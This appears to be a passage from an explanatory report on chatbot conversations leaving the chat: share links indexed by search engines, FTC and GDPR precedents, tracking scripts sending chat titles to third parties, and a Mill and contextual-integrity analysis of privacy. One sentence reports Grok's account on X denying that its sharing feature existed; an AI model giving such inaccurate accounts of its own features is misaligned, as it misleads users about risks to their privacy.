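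Google launched a social network called Buzz inside Gmail in 2010. The FTC alleged that Google enrolled people in some of its features even if they had declined to join, and hadn't made clear that it would publish a list of the contacts they emailed most. Google settled in 2011 without a fine, but accepted 20 years of independent privacy audits. A settlement like this matters most if the company breaks it. In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million to settle an FTC allegation that it had broken this one, in a case about web tracking that was unrelated to Buzz.

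Venmo, a payment app owned by PayPal, showed users' payments in a public feed by default. In 2018, the FTC alleged that Venmo hadn't properly explained how to keep payments private. Even if a user restricted the audience for future payments in one setting, a payment could still become public unless they also changed a second setting. PayPal settled too, so no court ruled on either complaint.

In both cases, the company gave users a control that didn't do what they would expect. A chatbot's "share" button could raise the same problem.

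### ChatGPT, Grok and Meta under these rules

No regulator or court seems to have judged any of the three designs, so applying the rules to them takes some guesswork.

ChatGPT's checkbox would probably withstand a legal challenge. Users had to opt in specifically to search engine indexing, which seems to meet even the stricter reading of Article 25(2). A European regulator could still object to the word "discoverable", because the EDPB expects clear and plain language when the user needs it. In the US, the FTC would have trouble calling the checkbox deceptive, because OpenAI stated directly beneath it that the chat could appear in web searches.

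xAI would have more to fear over Grok's button. If Forbes was right that users saw no warning, they agreed to create a link but never had a chance to decide about search engines. The default that let everyone find a Facebook user is a reasonably close precedent. An American lawyer could also call xAI's FAQ a half-truth, because it warned about links that users posted but not about those that Grok's website reportedly published. It wouldn't help that Elon Musk had cheered on X when Grok's account there denied that the sharing feature existed.

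Meta's feed is the hardest to judge. Users pressed "Share" and then published the post, so they clearly intervened. The dispute would be about whether the screens gave them enough information, and the TikTok decision suggests that a European regulator would examine the wording closely. According to City AM's *Inside the privacy risks of Meta's new AI app*, Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, said a confusing design can create a compliance risk even when the company includes warnings.

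In the US, Meta could point out that it promised to post nothing unless users chose to share it, and kept that promise. The FTC would have to show that reasonable users misunderstood the button, and nobody seems to have surveyed them. But Meta is already under an FTC order that requires it to review the privacy risks of new products before launch. The FTC could ask for the review of the Discover feed and seek fines if Meta hadn't done one.

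### Has anyone taken the companies to court?

No regulator seems to have announced an inquiry into the shared chats of 2025 and 2026, and no lawsuit about them seems to have become public. Complaints to regulators often stay confidential, so some may exist. Several proceedings from the same period involve the same companies but concern other practices:

- On 10 June 2025, consumer and privacy groups asked the FTC to investigate chatbots on Character AI and Meta AI that posed as therapists, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP and Partners File FTC Complaint Concerning Mental Health Chat(ter)bots* (2025).
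- On 19 August 2025, ten members of the US Senate (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, mainly about chatbots that flirted with children. They cited WIRED's report on the Discover feed in a footnote about children's data, but none of their eleven questions was about the feed.
- After Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use chatbot conversations to target advertising, a coalition asked the FTC to stop the plan and enforce its existing orders against Meta. EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta's Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* describes the request.
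- In a Californian class action, users accuse OpenAI of passing their queries to Meta and Google through tracking tools, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Data Sharing With Meta and Google* (2026). A similar case against Perplexity, Meta and Google ended when the plaintiff withdrew it, as reported by Tsai, in *Lawsuits Claim OpenAI and Perplexity Shared User Data for Advertising*.

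The shortage of cases doesn't mean that the companies acted lawfully. A plaintiff in an American federal court has to show a concrete injury, and nobody seems to have documented one from these exposures. The plaintiff would also have to explain why they clicked to share the chat, and might have to draw new attention to it in the process.

### When an employee shares the chat

Suppose Ruth's accountant had asked Claude to check her books and shared the chat with a colleague, who put the link in a public task list. Ruth would probably complain to the accountancy firm, which had promised to keep her affairs confidential. The firm couldn't answer simply by blaming Anthropic.

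Under the GDPR, the firm must keep its clients' personal data secure. If it has a personal data breach, it normally has to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. India's data protection law can also require notification, and Business Standard puts the maximum penalty at 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees. Baviskar warned that exposures like these can go unnoticed for weeks because they don't look like an attack.

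The firm could also face a claim for breach of confidence or a contract dispute, two of the risks that Mishcon de Reya lists. It could lose protection for its own trade secrets too, because the EU and the US protect them only if the business took reasonable steps to keep them secret. That is hard to show if staff could publish them through their personal chatbot accounts.

An employer isn't liable for everything its staff do. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court decided that the supermarket chain Morrisons wasn't liable when an employee published colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge. But Ruth's accountant was trying to do his job when he shared the chat, so his firm would find it harder to rely on that decision.

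Lawyers at Mishcon de Reya advise a firm that suspects a leak to look for share links in its collaboration tools and browser histories, and to search the web for its name, email domains and projects. They recommend saving the pages and logs before asking anyone to remove the material. Otherwise the firm may be unable to show a client or regulator what was visible and for how long.

It is easier for a firm to prevent public links than to remove them later. A firm that gives its staff company accounts can leave public links switched off, as they are by default on Claude's business plans. If an employee shares a chat from a personal account, only the employee or the provider can switch off the link, and the employee may have left the firm by the time anyone finds it.

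## How often does a private answer leave the conversation, and what follows?

Very few chatbot conversations end up in Google's search results. No provider has published how many, but OpenAI's ChatGPT usage figures allow a rough estimate.

### A rate for ChatGPT

The best count of ChatGPT chats in Google is 404 Media's figure of nearly 100,000. To turn this into a rate, we need the number of conversations people had during the roughly 90 days that ChatGPT's search checkbox existed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by OpenAI staff, reports 2.627 billion messages a day from personal accounts in late June 2025.

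A share link normally shows a whole conversation, so the messages have to be converted into conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analyses the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 American users, who sent about 1.1 million messages in some 395,000 conversations. That is 2.8 messages per conversation. If ChatGPT users in general were similar, the arithmetic is:

- 2.6 billion messages a day × 90 days = 234 billion messages
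- 234 billion messages ÷ 2.8 = about 84 billion conversations
- 84 billion conversations ÷ 100,000 indexed chats = one indexed chat for every 840,000 conversations.

At that pace, people started another 100,000 conversations about every nine seconds.

The largest known source of error is the number of messages per conversation, which varies a lot between studies:

| Messages per conversation | Whose conversations | Resulting rate |
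|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Users of WildChat, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 2.8 | American users in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* | 1 in 840,000 |
| 5.3 | People who shared ChatGPT conversations, in *ShareChat* | 1 in 440,000 |
| 6.0 | Heavy ChatGPT users in *Bowling with ChatGPT* | 1 in 390,000 |

The figure of 2.8 is probably too low, because the researchers split long sessions into separate topics, while a share link would show the whole session. But 6.0 is probably too high for ordinary users, since that study recruited only people with at least 100 conversations.

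People also sent fewer messages in April than in June, which probably makes the total too high by less than a tenth. The researcher may have missed some indexed chats, and some users must have shared conversations from before the checkbox existed. But even if Google had listed three times as many chats and every conversation had six messages, the rate would be only about 1 in 130,000.

### Why a tiny share can be a lot of people

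By this estimate, each of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users had around 120 conversations in those 90 days. If every indexed chat came from a different person, about one user in 7,000 had a chat in Google's index. If the indexed chats resembled the shared ones that Mollaeefar and colleagues studied, they contained more than 2,000 serious disclosures.

The rate is also an average that includes people who never shared anything, so someone who ticked the box and posted the link on Reddit ran a far higher risk than 1 in 840,000.

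Donated chat histories could help show how much higher. *Bowling with ChatGPT* offered participants an extra dollar for the list of conversations they had shared with others. Dividing the number of conversations listed by the same people's total would give a sharing rate, at least for heavy users willing to hand over the list.

### Copying and screenshots

A count of pages in Google covers only one search engine and one way for a conversation to reach other people. The *ShareChat* researchers thought it would be too much work to monitor every site where people post share links. Links sent in private messages are even harder to count, and many answers leave the conversation without a link.

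Private answers probably leave a conversation most often by being copied. According to Chatterji and colleagues, about 40% of work-related messages to ChatGPT in June 2025 were about writing, or some 286 million messages a day. In about two thirds of writing messages, work-related or not, users asked ChatGPT to change a text they already had, for example by editing or translating it. Some of these texts are only for the user, but emails and reports usually have other readers. If 1 in 100 of the work-related writing messages led to text that somebody else read, nearly 3 million answers a day would leave ChatGPT this way, compared with about 1,100 indexed chats a day.

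Most of this copying is intentional and harmless. If Ruth asks for a letter to her employees, she wants them to read the letter, and she doesn't send them the conversation. But recipients often can't tell where a copied answer came from, so outsiders have no good way to count these answers.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found that 46% of 647 Americans in an online experiment had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. People who take part in online studies may use AI more than most. Participants read an email and gave their impression of the sender. When the researchers didn't mention AI, participants judged the sender almost exactly as they did when told a person had written every word.

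Screenshots of conversations were already common in ChatGPT's first months. In *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) compared what speakers of different languages asked, using images of conversations posted in tweets up to 2 May 2023. Chinese speakers mostly used chatbots in place of a search engine, while Italian speakers tended to ask for help with problems or for something creative or entertaining.

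A screenshot has no link that the user can switch off, and closed sharing doesn't prevent one.

### Tracking scripts

Tracking scripts can send part of a conversation elsewhere when the user has done nothing but use the chatbot, whereas someone who copies an answer or takes a screenshot knows they're doing it.

Many websites load small programs from other companies to count visitors, measure how well ads work or record how people use a page. On a chatbot's website, these programs run on the same page as the conversation. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested 20 popular chatbots in April 2026. They created new accounts, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded everything the browser sent. Seventeen of the chatbots sent some information to at least one outside company.

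Fifteen chatbots sent outside companies the address of the conversation or another identifier. If the address only opens for the user's own account, the company can't read the conversation, but it can tell that two visits concerned the same one. If the address opens for anyone, as a share link does, the company can read the conversation too. The researchers tested ordinary chats, not share pages, so their result doesn't show that 15 chatbots gave away what users had written.

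Three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, did send plain text to Microsoft Clarity, a session replay service that records a page so the site's owner can later watch how visitors used it. On a chatbot's page, the recording can include the conversation. Clarity received the question about the pregnancy test and parts of the answer, along with the name and email address of the test account.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027; available by October 2026) reports a larger test, covering the websites of 42 chatbot services, including 17 for health, law or education. It found that 21 sent conversation titles to tracking companies, and nine sent the user's exact words.

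A title can reveal much more than an identifier, because most chatbots automatically title each conversation with a summary of the question, and the chatbot's website uses that as the page title. Tracking scripts routinely collect page titles. This is fairly harmless when the page is called "Men's Running Shoes", but if Ruth's conversation is called "Telling staff about closure and illness", the same script sends that title.

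The researchers started two conversations on each service and switched between them, because many trackers react to what a user does. They examined nine of the services more closely. Six sent a title or the user's words as soon as the user submitted a question, and all nine sent a title when the user went back to an older conversation. A test with a single question can therefore miss some of the tracking.

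In many cases the tracking company could also identify the user. Thirteen of the 25 general-purpose chatbots sent titles or users' words to a tracker, and on eight of these a single company also received the user's email address. One of the health services forwarded, word for word, a test message about feeling anxious and sleeping badly.

Neither study shows that a person at a tracking company read any of this or that it became public. The results also can't be added to the rate for ChatGPT, because half of the services don't necessarily account for half of all conversations. ChatGPT alone has far more users than most of the others combined. It was one of the services that sent titles to trackers, in its case Meta's, but Bekos and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok have since removed the trackers responsible. While those trackers were in place, they may have collected titles from more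 conversations than ever appeared in Google. We can't tell how many, because the researchers tested from one place in the United States and accepted every tracking consent request.

Users can stop this tracking by blocking the scripts in their browser. Seven of the chatbots that Jazlan and colleagues tested also had a private or temporary mode, and in that mode the researchers saw neither the conversation nor the user's identity reach an outside company.

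### Does an answer concern only the person who asked?

The ways a private answer can leave a conversation matter to the argument that a consenting adult's wishes should decide what a chatbot tells them, because the answer concerns only them. By this reasoning, if Ruth wants a blunt account of her chances of recovery, nobody else has to read it, and it's hard to see why anyone else should have a say.

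The argument goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). In chapter 1, he claims that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill argues that people should be free to do what affects only themselves, or affects others only with their free and "undeceived" consent. He knew that almost anything a person does can affect others indirectly, so he limits this freedom to conduct that affects only the person "directly, and in the first instance".

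In chapter 4, Mill considers the objection that nobody lives in complete isolation. A man who drinks may upset his family and set a bad example. Mill thinks society should put up with these indirect effects for the sake of freedom, unless the person breaks a definite duty or creates "a definite risk of damage" to somebody else. He says nobody should be punished just for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty.

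Mill's argument gives only limited support here, because he was writing about when society may stop people from doing something, and a company that declines to answer a question hasn't forced anyone to do anything. In chapter 1, he also says that expressing and publishing opinions belongs to the part of life that concerns other people, and he defends it mainly because it is so closely connected with freedom of thought. So even for Mill, the freedom to read an answer in private doesn't automatically include the freedom to put it on the web.

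The argument also depends on the factual claim that the answer stays with the person who asked. There are three ways to respond to the fact that answers sometimes reach other people.

A defender of the argument can say that whoever takes an answer out of the conversation is responsible for that later act. On this view, the chatbot's answer did no harm while only Ruth could read it, and Ellen is responsible for what happened on the forum. We usually think about diaries and letters this way. The reply works well for copying and screenshots, but not for tracking scripts, because the company that built the page causes the text to leave, and this may happen as soon as the user submits the question. The reply also fits poorly when a user presses "share" without understanding who can read the result, because Mill required consent to be undeceived.

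Foreseeability is more useful when applied to a particular request than to all conversations at once. A letter that Ruth wants to send to her staff will almost certainly leave the conversation, whereas a question about her illness probably won't. With billions of conversations a month, a provider can be sure that some will get out. A critic can say that an answer was never really confined to one person if its leaving was foreseeable, but by that standard a diary isn't private either, because a burglar or a relative might read it.

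A more moderate reply is that it depends on whether the text would harm other people once public. This comes closest to Mill's chapter 4, because the test is a definite risk rather than any possible effect. To apply it, somebody has to guess how likely the text is to leave the conversation and what effect it would then have.

### Three cases

The replies give different results depending on what the conversation is about, and on who would be harmed.

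| Conversation | Harm to the user if it gets out | Harm to others if it gets out | Harm to others if it stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health confession | Embarrassment, or trouble at work | Usually little, unless it reveals a relative's condition | Hardly any |
| A chat about a named colleague | A quarrel, or discipline at work | Damage to the colleague's reputation or job | The user may treat the colleague unfairly |
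| Dangerous instructions | Suspicion, or a police investigation | More people can follow them | The user may follow them |

Because nearly all the harm from an exposed health confession falls on the person who asked, the chance of exposure is no reason for the chatbot to refuse to answer. The provider does have good reason to prevent the exposure, since Ruth agreed to hear about her illness but never agreed to let a supplier read about it. All three replies allow the chatbot to answer her, though the first could unfairly blame her for misunderstanding the share button.

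The chat about a colleague is harder. Suppose Ruth names the employee who is always late and asks whether he might be drinking. She can't consent on his behalf. People have always discussed their colleagues with friends, and it would be absurd for a chatbot to refuse such questions. But if it answers that he probably has a drinking problem, Ruth may dismiss him over that guess, even if the chat never leaves her account. If the chat becomes public, his next employer could read it too.

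As in the moderate reply, the chatbot can help Ruth talk to her employee about lateness without presenting a guess about him as fact. Ruth loses very little from this precaution, and it protects him better whether or not the chat becomes public.

Whether an answer leaves the conversation matters much less when it contains dangerous instructions. Someone who asks how to poison a water supply may use the answer without ever sharing it. Publication increases the danger by adding readers, as with the harmful Grok chats that Google listed, but a low rate of exposure wouldn't make such answers safe. The argument from consent doesn't apply, because the people who drink the water haven't consented.

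Some instructions, such as advice on a risky solo climb, endanger only the person who follows them. Mill would leave an adult free to take that risk, and an adult stranger who found the advice online would have the same choice. But he excluded children from this freedom, and a child could also find the page.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how the company wants its chatbot to behave, makes a similar distinction. Under it, Claude should consider, among other things, whether a risk would fall only on people who have consented to it. Claude should also imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best overall. This is a better way to think about dangerous instructions than asking whether one conversation will leak, since a chatbot that gives them to one person will probably give them to others who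 ask.

### What was breached if nobody was harmed?

Mill's argument is about harm, but people can object to an exposure that harmed no one. Suppose a few strangers read Ruth's chat, forgot about it and never met her. When she found out, she would probably still feel that something had gone wrong.

Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, explains why. It holds that people always share information in a particular setting, and that each setting has norms about where the information may go. A flow of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting it came from, even if the information was already public. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, describe such a flow by five elements. When Ruth sends Ellen her link, these are:

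- the sender, Ruth
- the recipient, Ellen
- the people the information is about, Ruth and her two employees
- the kind of information, which includes Ruth's health and her accounts
- the condition on which she shares it, here that Ellen will use it to help her.

If any of these changes, it's a different flow, and somebody has to justify it again. When Ellen posts the link on the forum, the sender and the recipients change, and nobody who reads the chat there has any understanding with Ruth. When Google lists the page, the recipients also include suppliers and customers who are just looking up the bakery. The page was already open to anyone with the address, but that doesn't justify the new flows, because Ruth's understanding with Ellen was about who would read the chat and why.

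The theory also explains what is wrong with the tracking. The user writes to get an answer, but an advertising company receives part of the conversation to measure its adverts. This breaks the terms on which the user shared the text, even if no person ever reads it. Sending only an identifier is less serious because it reveals much less.

The main difficulty is that chatbots are new and their norms aren't settled. Meta could say that posting conversations is normal in an app with a public feed. Cheon and colleagues accept that there are no established norms, so they start from their own principle, that companies should use conversations only to provide answers and must justify any other use. They admit that this is a moral choice, not something they observed among users. Someone who starts from a different principle may reach a different verdict, though it's hard to think of a principle that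 would let a stranger read about Ruth's illness because her sister wanted advice.

There is sometimes a good case for disclosing a private conversation against the user's wishes. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but didn't tell the police, and in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. A credible threat is what Mill would call a definite risk of damage to others. But some people who write threats never intend to act on them, and reporting them to the police can harm them badly.

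Companies could at least tell users in advance when they will make a report. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six large American AI companies and found that none disclosed the specific facts that would lead to a report, or whether the user would be told afterwards.
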